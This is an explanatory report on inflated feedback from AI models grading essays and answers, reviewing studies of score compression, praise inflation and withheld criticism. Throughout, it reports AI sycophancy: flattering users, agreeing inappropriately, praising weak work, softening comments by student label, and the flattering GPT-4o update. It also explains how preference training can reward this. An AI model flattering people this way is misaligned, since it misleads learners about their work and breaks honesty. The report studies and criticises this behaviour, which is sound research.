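# How inflated AI feedback affects learners and workers who depend on it

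## What inflated feedback means and why AI systems may give it

Feedback is inflated when it rates a piece of work higher than competent judges applying a stated standard would. Teachers and managers have always given some inflated feedback. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a newer concern because students and workers now ask them to mark essays, review code and comment on reports. If these systems rate work too generously, the people who rely on them may stop revising too early, learn less, or overestimate their ability.

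In an invented example, a first-year history student writes 800 words arguing that the printing press caused the Reformation. Her prose is tidy, but her only argument is that the press came first. Her teacher gives the essay 9 out of 20 and writes, "Clear opening, but coming first isn't the same as causing. Cologne was full of printers and stayed Catholic. Explain that." She pastes the same draft into a chatbot, which gives it 15 out of 20 and calls it compelling and well structured, with a confident thesis. The chatbot adds that one more example could make the essay even stronger.

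A reply like that can be too generous in several ways, and a study that measures one of them can easily miss the others.

*Score inflation* means marks that are higher on average than those qualified human markers give the same work. Establishing it requires many essays and an AI average above the teachers' average. The six-point gap on this one essay isn't enough, since two teachers can also differ by several points.

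*Score compression* means that marks are bunched in the middle of the scale. Suppose teachers give five essays 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, and a chatbot gives them 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Both sets average 12, so there is no score inflation, but the essay that teachers gave a 9 now gets an 11, and the best essay drops from 18 to 14.

*Praise inflation* means that comments stay just as complimentary or positive in tone when the work is poor. If the chatbot also calls the essay worth 18 "compelling and well structured", the phrase carries no information. Praise can be inflated even when the mark is right, for example if the chatbot gave the draft a 9 but still called it compelling.

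*Withheld criticism* means leaving out a fault that a competent reviewer would have named, in this case the confusion of sequence with cause. Every sentence in the chatbot's comment might be defensible (the thesis *is* confident), but the student still doesn't hear the one thing she needs to hear. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe this as a normal feature of human flattery, which often relies on accurate statements and leaves out the faults.

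Feedback can be warm without being inflated. The teacher could have written a much gentler comment and kept both the 9 and Cologne. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that AI tutors must be willing to correct students. They object when a tutor endorses or obscures a mistake it should have corrected, not when a reply is merely warm, cautious or deferential.

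*Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy, is one possible cause of inflated feedback. Another is incompetence, since a model that can't distinguish weak arguments from strong ones will overrate weak ones without flattering anyone. No one can tell from a single inflated mark which cause produced it, but the two call for different remedies.

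### What a claim of harm needs

A student can use a comment as information about the gap between her draft and the standard, as motivation to keep going, and as evidence of her own ability, for example when she decides whether to take the advanced course. Inflated feedback makes the information and the evidence less accurate almost by definition, but its effect on motivation is less clear. Kasneci and Kasneci note, as an objection to their own position, that strong correction can make some learners less engaged or less persistent, and that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. So an inflated comment that keeps a discouraged student writing might help her.

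That means showing that AI feedback is too generous doesn't yet show that it hurts anyone. A claim of harm needs a chain:

1. The feedback is too generous, measured against a standard.
2. The recipient believes it.
3. Effort or choices change as a result.
4. Unaided performance (what the person can later do without AI help) suffers, or self-assessment accuracy does (how closely a person's estimate of their own performance matches the measured performance).

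The chain can break anywhere. Some people plainly don't believe the praise. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025 and found many users who had caught the flattery. One startup founder had fed ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas as a test and got support for all of them. Other users compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or submitted their own writing when they already knew how good it was. But people who believed the praise have little reason to post about it, so Reddit can't tell us what share of users discount it. Seeing through flattery may not fully protect people either. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which computer-generated flattery improved people's mood and their opinion of the system even when they recognised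 it as insincere. (That is evidence about liking, which is not the same as belief.)

A score could also raise or lower a student's effort. A student who gets a 15 might stop revising, and one who gets a 9 might drop the course. A better second draft wouldn't show that the student had learned, because the chatbot may have supplied the improvement, so the test is the next essay she writes alone.

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to test these later links. Researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of feedback, so the groups start out alike on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the feedback. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between groups in standard deviations of the outcome (written SD, *d* or *g*). If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and one group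 averages 2 points more than the other, the effect is 0.2 SD.

Solid survey figures on how many students or workers ask AI for feedback are hard to find. Kasneci and Kasneci cite surveys in which up to 90% of students use language models in everyday learning tasks, but that figure covers every kind of use, so it gives only an upper limit on the share who ask for feedback on their own work. There is even less data on workers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and about a quarter of those concerned careers and professional life. That count includes questions like whether to take a job, but not requests to review a report.

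### How training can reward praise

Developers start with a model that predicts text and train it further on examples of good answers. The next stage is preference training, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes roughly as follows. Crowd-workers see a prompt with two or more answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to score any answer by how much people would like it. The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

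This process can produce flattery even if nobody asks for it. A crowd-worker comparing the two comments on the Reformation essay would need time and some knowledge of history to check the point about Cologne, but could enjoy the pleasant comment immediately. If raters choose the pleasant comment slightly more often than its accuracy deserves, pleasantness earns a higher score, and the last step of training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise that score.

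In an early demonstration that AI feedback can follow the user's opinion, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then asked about the same texts again, adding a line such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments often became more positive when the user claimed to have written or liked the text, and more negative when the user disliked it. A student who criticises her own draft may therefore get feedback that is too harsh. Those models are long out of date, and no competent judge assessed what each text deserved, so the experiment shows bias towards the user's opinion but not how inflated the comments were.

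The same researchers examined whether preference data was the cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human choices and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

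They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, although on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the agreeable answers were the best of thousands of attempts. Still, it suggests that the reward for flattery depends a good deal on how good the honest alternative is.

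Newer work suggests that people prefer agreeable answers only modestly, which weakens the claim that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Much of the preference also appeared where agreement was right, as it is when a student has written a good paragraph and says so. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, the gaps were 15.1, 11.5 and 3.1 points.

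A small bias can grow in training. Developers increasingly let an AI judge rate answers against a written rubric, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for appealing values such as empathy. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that challenged the user. The researchers then trained a small Meta model on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 others that favoured the opposite of each value. At the tenth training step, how often the model agreed when it shouldn't have differed by 0.34 percentage points between the two sets. By step 1,000 the gap was 2.95 points, and for supportiveness it was nearly 6. The researchers had picked these values because they looked likely to cause trouble, and 20 random ones gave effects in both directions. The result therefore shows that training can amplify a bias in this way, but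 not how much this affects commercial chatbots.

The largest measured effect came after training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. The profiles and messages were synthetic, but if the pattern holds for real students, those who seem closed to disagreement will get less criticism than those who seem open to it.

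### The GPT-4o update and what laboratories report now

In April 2025 OpenAI released a strikingly flattering version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

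OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism above well. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it notes that users' ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its account is an early assessment of its own mistake and includes no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so it is good supporting evidence but not proof.

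OpenAI released the new model because its standard tests looked fine and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. OpenAI already had a written rule that the model should not be "a sponge that doles out praise", which The Decoder had quoted in *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. A school that judges its AI marker by asking students whether they like the feedback could miss inflated praise for the same reason.

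By 2026 AI laboratories were publishing measurements of sycophancy, though mostly not in feedback on work. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Its automated grader checked, among other things, whether praise was in proportion to merit. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't, which matters for students who dispute a low mark. Anthropic then trained newer models on scenarios built from these patterns, and the rate in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, though the company says it can't tell how much of that came from the new training data. In one example that does involve work, a user seeking praise for their writing ended up asking how intelligent it showed them to be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them far too much, while the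 newer Mythos Preview declined to judge because it said it knew too little.

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance with the company's behaviour rules rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures are harder to apply to inflated feedback because the rules cover everything from safety to style, and the overall score doesn't separate out flattery.

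Efforts to reduce flattery can also make AI feedback too negative. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or dismissive.

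## Comparisons of AI marks with human marks on student work

In studies published in 2026, more AI models marked below human markers on average than above them, and the same model could be harsher or more lenient than humans depending on its instructions. But most studies that checked whether models bunch their marks in the middle of the scale found that they do, so a student with a poor draft can get an inflated mark even from a model that is harsh overall.

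These comparisons test only whether AI marks are inflated, which is the first step in any harm to students, since none of them tracked what students did with their marks.

### Average bias on school essays

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested the most models. They used 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 from ASAP 2.0, a public collection in which human raters had given each essay a single score from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which a school can run itself because their trained parameters are public, scored all 1,000 essays. Four proprietary models, all versions of Claude, scored only the first 50. Every model received the official rubric and an instruction to act as an expert rater, but no sample essays.

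Average bias, the model's mean score minus the human mean, ranged from -0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to +0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Twelve of the 18 open-weight models scored below the human raters, but three were less than 0.05 points below and so were barely harsher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though closely related to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a bias of only -0.04.

Researchers in this field usually report something else, a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreements between two markers with the disagreements that chance would produce if each marker kept the same mix of marks but assigned them without regard to the other's:

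κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the humans scored i and the model scored j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and K is the number of score levels, here six. The weight w makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

The best open-weight model's agreement with human raters was 0.604, and the median was 0.481. Human raters of these essays agree with each other at 0.745, and automated scoring is usually required to reach 0.70 for operational use.

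Kappa can't show whether a marker is lenient, and a little algebra explains why. The formula is equivalent to

κ = 2·r·sₕ·sₘ / (sₕ² + sₘ² + d²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of marks, sₕ and sₘ are their standard deviations, and d is the average bias. Imagine a model that ranks these essays perfectly but is half a point too harsh on every one. Its kappa is about 0.90. A second model ranks them perfectly with no average bias, but its marks have only 62% of the human spread, and its kappa is also about 0.90. A half-point error in the other direction would give the same figure again, because the formula squares d.

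### How compression hides progress

The 62% is a real figure. It is the spread of the median open-weight model in Rangel and Davalos's test, and every one of the 18 compressed the scale. Of all their scores, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that humans scored 1 averaged 2.15 from the models, and essays that humans scored 6 averaged 4.00. (Only ten essays in the sample had a human score of 6, so the second average is much shakier than the first, which rests on 79.)

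Judging by those two averages, five points on the human scale roughly correspond to 4.00 − 2.15 = 1.85 points on the models' scale. If the relation is linear, a one-point improvement on the human scale raises the models' mark by about 0.37 points.

Suppose human markers would give a pupil's work a 2 at the start of a term and a 4 at the end. On that line, the models' average mark for her work rises from 2.52 to 3.26. But models give whole numbers, and both averages round to 3, so she could easily see no change in her mark even though her work has gone from weak to good. The first 3 was also inflated, so she may not have known how much she needed to improve.

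A constant offset does much less damage than compression. If a marker were half a point too harsh on everything, a student who improved from 2 to 4 would see her marks rise from 1.5 to 3.5, and anyone who knew about the offset could add the half point back. Compression can't be corrected by adding the same number to every mark, because it makes marks too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. The average bias doesn't reveal it either. Kimi-K2.6 had an average bias of only -0.01 but compressed the scale like the other models.

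The slope of 0.37 somewhat overstates the compression, because it also reflects ordinary disagreement about which essays are better. A marker with the full human spread would still have a slope below 1 if it ranked some essays differently. Random error in the human scores also lowers the slope. An essay with a human score of 1 is more likely to have had an unlucky reading than a lucky one, so a second human would probably score it slightly higher (regression to the mean). But this can't explain all of the compression. With raters agreeing at about 0.75, a marker free of random error would still have roughly 86% of the human spread, and the median model had 62%.

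The paper's abstract attributes the pattern to "all models", but it is less clear whether the proprietary models also compress marks, because the appendix gives only the kappa for the four Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about as good as a second human, while Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 reached 0.613 and 0.511. These figures come from only fifty essays, so they are imprecise (the interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85), and only about four of the essays would be a 5 or 6 if they resembled the full sample. A marker with 62% of the human spread can still reach a kappa of 0.90, so a high kappa doesn't rule out compression.

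### University essays

Better evidence on commercial models comes from *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), which used 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan had already marked for students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again on the usual 0–100 scale. All three marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low.

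OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report on the same essays, found that every model on average gave several points more than human markers to essays the humans had marked at 50, and several points less to those marked at 75. The spread of the models' marks was between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university.

To try to remove this compression, the researchers tested 27 prompts per model, with and without the marking rubric, the typical distribution of marks, and a warning that AI markers compress the scale. The marks were still compressed with the best prompt for each model. Averaging the three models didn't remove the compression either, because they all erred in the same direction.

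The psychology study doesn't show that the models were generous on average. According to OpRaise, AI marks went from higher than human marks to lower somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. Human marks at Cambridge averaged 68, so the models probably gave the typical Cambridge essay a lower mark than human markers did. The winning prompts also included the distribution of marks at that university, which pulls each model's average towards the human one. A student who pastes an essay into a chatbot doesn't supply that information.

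A different study, of bioscience essays, found that most AI marks were higher than the human marks. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) gave 50 first-year essays to ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant through the ordinary web interface. Each model marked the essays under four conditions: with only the rubric, with the rubric and all the essays in one continuous chat, with some human marks as examples, and with human marks plus the markers' comments.

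Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that the average AI mark was higher than the average human mark "in all but one case", which is roughly right. The human average was 66.1, and six of the eight combinations of model and condition were clearly higher, by 2 to 7.3 points. ChatGPT-4o with only the rubric was 1.2 points higher, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.1 with only the rubric was 3.6 points lower.

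With the same rubric, the same GPT-5.1 gave marks that were 7.3 points too high when it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. This swing of almost 11 points is enough to move an essay up a degree class. The researchers could only speculate that marks drift upwards as the chat goes on. If they do, a student who keeps submitting new drafts in one long chat could see her marks rise for reasons unrelated to her revisions.

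The AI marks in Kay and colleagues' study were severely compressed. The researchers estimated that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 points more from the AI, and an essay with an 80 about 13 points less. The AI would therefore give the first essay about 66 and the second about 67, so its marks would carry almost no information about quality. The estimate probably overstates the compression, because only one academic marked each essay and the researchers deliberately picked essays from across the range of those marks, which makes regression to the mean likely. But separately from that estimate, the AI marks also had a narrower spread than the human marks in every condition.

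The models usually gave an essay the same mark each time, which may mislead students. When the OpRaise team had essays marked again on different days, Gemini gave the identical mark 99% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. A student who checks a chatbot's mark by asking again will therefore usually get the same mark, whether or not it was right.

### Severity and halo

Researchers who study human examiners have long separated *severity*, a marker's general tendency to mark low or high, from accuracy in ranking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to AI in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

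Eleven of the 12 models gave lower scores on average than the human markers. The most lenient, Meta's Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Judged by correlation alone, the 12 models would look nearly interchangeable, even though the most lenient and the harshest differed by an average of 219 points.

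All 11 models that completed the test marked 1,400 American school essays more harshly than two trained raters did. Anthropic's provider withdrew another model, Sonnet 4, partway through. Averaged over four sets of essays, the models' marks were lower than the raters' by 12% to 31% of the scale. The two raters differed from each other by about 1%.

Marking severity also changed when a provider replaced a model with its successor. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the Brazilian marks by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A student who submits essays before and after such an update could mistake the change in severity for her own progress or decline.

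The audit also provides the best reason to doubt that compression is universal. Compression at first looked enormous, with models averaging 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 too low on the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli then checked for regression to the mean on the American essays, using one human rater's marks to sort them by quality and the other's to judge the models. All 11 models still compressed marks on two of the four essay sets, but compression disappeared on one set and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. So compression is common but depends on the task, and studies with a single human mark per essay tend to exaggerate it.

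*Halo* is a different error, in which an overall impression of an essay affects the separate marks for its parts. A tidy essay with a bad argument might get an inflated mark for argument because it reads well. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between the separate marks after allowing for the quality of the essay and the severity of the marker.

The planned test suggested, by a narrow margin, that models had more halo than trained humans, but it compared models on Brazilian essays with humans on American ones. When both marked the same American essays, the models had less halo. In one set the median model had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans, and in another 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the question as open, which seems right because the figures for the same humans changed a great deal with the method of calculation. Whatever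 the answer, a simple precaution is to ask for each criterion in a separate request, which cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 among six inexpensive models.

### Why the studies disagree

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests) open-weight models on almost 40,000 essays from three collections. Every model gave lower scores on average than the human markers in every collection, with both a short prompt and a detailed one.

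One of those collections was ASAP 2.0, though, and Rangel and Davalos also tested two of the models, so a model's bias on the same kind of essay can be compared across prompts.

| Model | Short prompt, Kucia and colleagues | Full rubric, Kucia and colleagues | Full rubric, Rangel and Davalos |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | -1.45 | -1.11 | -0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | -1.47 | -0.68 | -0.38 |

All of these figures are negative, but on a six-point scale the difference between -1.47 and -0.38 is very large. The samples and technical settings also differed, so the wording of the prompt may not account for the whole difference. For Llama 3.1 70B, Kucia and colleagues' best model, the full rubric reduced the bias from -0.39 to -0.05. But when a model had to score several traits at once, the long rubric usually made its marks harsher.

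The size and direction of the errors also depend on what is being marked. On essays by English learners, Llama 3.1 70B was about a full point too harsh on grammar on a five-point scale, but only 0.12 too harsh on cohesion. In another collection, with the short prompt, it was 0.50 too harsh on language and 0.18 too generous on content. Kay and colleagues' largest gaps followed the same pattern, with marks up to 16 points too high for content and up to 8 points too low for presentation. These errors can cancel out in an overall mark, making it look fair. But a student who can usually find her own spelling mistakes without a chatbot still needs someone else to notice a weak argument, like the one in the Reformation essay.

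Calling a model "lenient" or "harsh" doesn't mean much without naming the task, because the model's effect on marks is hard to separate from other factors. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) had models mark mock versions of GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three most neutral markers of the English essays. In Sunkavalli's audit, the same model was the harshest of the 11 on American school essays, with scores lower than the trained raters' by 31% of the scale.

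The GCSE results are also the most favourable to AI marking. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently, and on English essays GPT-5.5 agreed with them more closely (kappa 0.75) than they agreed with each other (0.65). This can happen when a marker lands near the average of two examiners, which puts it closer to each of them than they are to each other. The researchers work for Medly AI, which has a commercial interest in the result, and the English figures come from only eight questions. The researchers report average bias but not whether the models compressed the scale. The GCSE and psychology results could both be correct, because the GCSE answers were double-marked with a detailed mark scheme, while the psychology essays had neither two separate marks nor one shared scheme.

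Human markers also differ in how much they reward length. Human scores on the ASAP 2.0 essays have a correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the median model. As a result, the models overrated the shortest fifth of essays by about half a point and underrated the longest fifth by 0.78. At the British universities, AI marks rose with length, vocabulary and sentence complexity, while human marks barely did. A model that rewards length to the same degree everywhere could therefore mark long essays lower than human markers do in an American school and higher than they do at a British university.

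### Score calibration with a few human-marked essays

If a model ranks essays reasonably well but uses the scale badly, a teacher can mark a small sample and use those marks to adjust the model's scores for the rest. Rangel and Davalos tested this with samples of 25 to 400 essays. Their method learns five cut-points, the values at which a 1 becomes a 2, a 2 becomes a 3 and so on, and applies them to new essays.

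Calibrating one model this way did not work well, because a model that gives nearly everything a 2, 3 or 4 leaves the method little to work with. It did better with the average of the three best models, and much better after adding the length of the essay. In one run with 100 human-marked essays the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average AI score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

For a 610-word essay that all three models scored 3, this gives about 3.7. That falls between the third cut-point (3.43) and the fourth (4.08), so the calibrated score is 4. The human score was 5, so the correction reduced the error from two points to one.

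| Method (kappa on unseen essays) | 25 marked essays | 100 marked essays | 400 marked essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model, calibrated | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Three best models, calibrated | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Length alone, calibrated | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Three best models plus length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

With 100 marked essays, the full method agreed with human markers as closely as they agreed with each other. It gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that humans had scored that high, up from 9% for the best uncalibrated model. It gave a 1 to 45% of the essays that humans had scored 1, up from 21%, so more than half of these essays still got too high a mark.

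Word count predicted the human scores better than any open-weight model did, as the fourth row of the table shows. Adding length to the calibration therefore copies the human habit of giving longer essays higher scores, which may have little to do with quality, and a pupil who learned of this could pad her essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter. Without length, calibration helped only modestly.

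Sunkavalli's simpler correction, which adds back each model's average offset, shows another limit. With ten human-marked essays, it cut the typical error on the Brazilian scale from 191 points to 167, and with 100 essays it cut the error only slightly further, to 160. Before correction, Amazon's Nova Lite marked so harshly that, with a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correction with 100 essays reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised inflated passes to 16%.

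A school could do all this, but a student working alone can't, because she doesn't have 25 essays marked by her teacher. She also can't tell which model version, prompt and rubric the last calibration was for.

### What agreement with human markers cannot show

All these studies treat the human mark as correct, but teachers can be too generous as well. Suppose a department habitually gives ten marks too many. A model that copies its marks perfectly would have a bias of zero while inflating every essay by ten marks, and one that applies the written criteria correctly would look ten marks too harsh. The many findings of AI "harshness" could therefore partly reflect human generosity, and the two can't be separated with these comparisons.

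Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive grammar errors as long as the message is clear. Whether that is generosity or good judgement depends on the rubric. The Brazilian scores are even harder to interpret, because they come from online essay-correction platforms and the collection doesn't identify the evaluators. Even careful examiners are an imprecise standard, since Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between first and second markers on compulsory psychology courses that range from 0.47 to 0.93.

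The studies also test the model as an examiner. Researchers typically give it a rubric and ask for a number, and in most studies the prompt doesn't say that the author is reading. A student usually says that the essay is hers and asks for feedback. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, adding a line that claimed authorship often made the comments more positive. So although models tend to mark harshly as examiners, students have little assurance that replies in an ordinary chat will be as critical.

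## Comparisons of AI comments and tutoring replies with those of teachers

An AI model can give a fair or even harsh mark and still write a comment that is too kind. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) found that three models praised the worst answers in a computer science course at least twice as often as the instructors did, and pointed out far fewer misunderstandings. Yet only one of the three gave marks that were clearly too high on average. Other tests show that AI comments change depending on how the student is described, and that AI tutors sometimes abandon a correction when a student objects.

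### Praise for the weakest answers

The computer science answers came from ordinary assessments at Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain, where 79 students wrote 3,041 answers to 50 open-ended questions. Instructors gave each answer a mark from 0 to 10 and a comment, and so did DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompts included the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, but no examples of the instructors' marking (zero-shot prompting).

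Zhao and his co-authors searched the comments for words typical of praise ("correctly"), missing content ("lack"), misconceptions ("incorrect") and suggestions ("should"). They measured tone with VADER, a program that uses a list of positive and negative words to score a text from -1 to +1.

| Comments on answers that instructors graded 0–2 | Instructors | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Contain praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
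| Flag a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone | -0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

The models praised poor answers less than good ones, but not by enough. Praise appeared in 78% to 87% of all their comments and in about half of those on the worst answers. The instructors' praise fell much further, from 64% to 23%. The instructors' tone also rose steadily with the grade, reaching +0.45 for answers graded 8 to 10. The paper slightly overstates its case in calling the models' tone nearly flat, since it averaged 0.37 to 0.40 overall and was lower for the worst answers. But the models' tone stayed positive even where the instructors' turned slightly negative.

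The models' failure to point out misconceptions is more worrying than their extra praise. Even if the instructors also flagged every misconception that a model flagged, they named one that the model didn't in at least 24% of the worst answers. The models tended to comment on what an answer had left out. For the student with the Reformation essay, such a comment might be "You don't discuss cities that stayed Catholic." She could add a sentence about Cologne and still believe that if one event came before another, it must have caused it.

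The models also scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, but these scores rose and fell almost together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, so a student couldn't use them to find her weak point either.

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a model whose marks and comments diverge. Its marks averaged 0.55 points below the instructors', but it praised 83.5% of answers, compared with their 63.7%. Gemini's marks were almost unbiased on average (+0.06), and it praised 78.1%. Qwen was generous in both, with marks averaging 1.28 points too high and praise in 87.1% of comments. These averages could still hide compression of the marks into a narrower range than the instructors used.

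The measurements are fairly crude. A word search might count "not correctly explained" as praise, and it misses corrections that don't use the listed words. The researchers checked a sample by hand but reported no error rate. VADER scores "improve" as a positive word, which probably makes comments full of suggestions look warmer than they are. The AI comments were also less than half as long as the instructors' (23 to 28 words against 59), which leaves less room for a diagnosis. Still, missed corrections could explain the whole gap in how often comments addressed misconceptions only if the search missed more than three quarters of the models' corrections and none of the instructors'.

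It is less clear how far the result extends, because Qwen-flash and Gemini Flash-Lite are small, cheap models, all three models are now old, and all the answers came from one university. The instructors are also an imperfect standard, since they told almost none of the weakest students how to improve.

GPT-4's praise matched the quality of the work more closely in a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, coded 276 of its comments by hand and found praise or another personal remark in 68% of them. These remarks were far more common on answers with full points than on those with none, even though the platform's standing prompt called for "positive, motivating language". The questions were short and GPT-4 had the solutions, which makes it easier to tell good answers from bad ones. The study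 didn't include instructors' comments for comparison, so it can't show whether GPT-4 reduced its praise enough for weak answers.

The comments were less accurate for the students who most needed accurate feedback. Across all 2,389 comments from the exam, about 11% of those on wrong answers contained an error or something misleading, compared with under 3% of those on right answers.

### Identical essays with different student labels

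Praise and criticism can also depend on facts unrelated to the text. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that looks like a face. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages to help the student revise. Then they repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and compared how often each word appeared in the comments.

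When students were labelled Black rather than White, comments on the same essays contained "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Comments were also more encouraging when students were labelled as having a learning disability or low motivation. With the disability label, comments contained words such as "reasoning" and "argument" less often and "shorter" and "simpler" more often.

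Two other labels, English learner and below the class's standards, led the models to correct more. For English learners, the models concentrated on spelling, verbs and apostrophes and wrote less about evidence and reasoning. A student could receive a page of such corrections without learning that her argument fails, so a comment can leave out criticism of the argument even when it contains no flattery. Students described as below the class's standards got blunt remarks about errors, while those described as above them got "compelling" and "excellent", so these models weren't simply being gentle with weak students.

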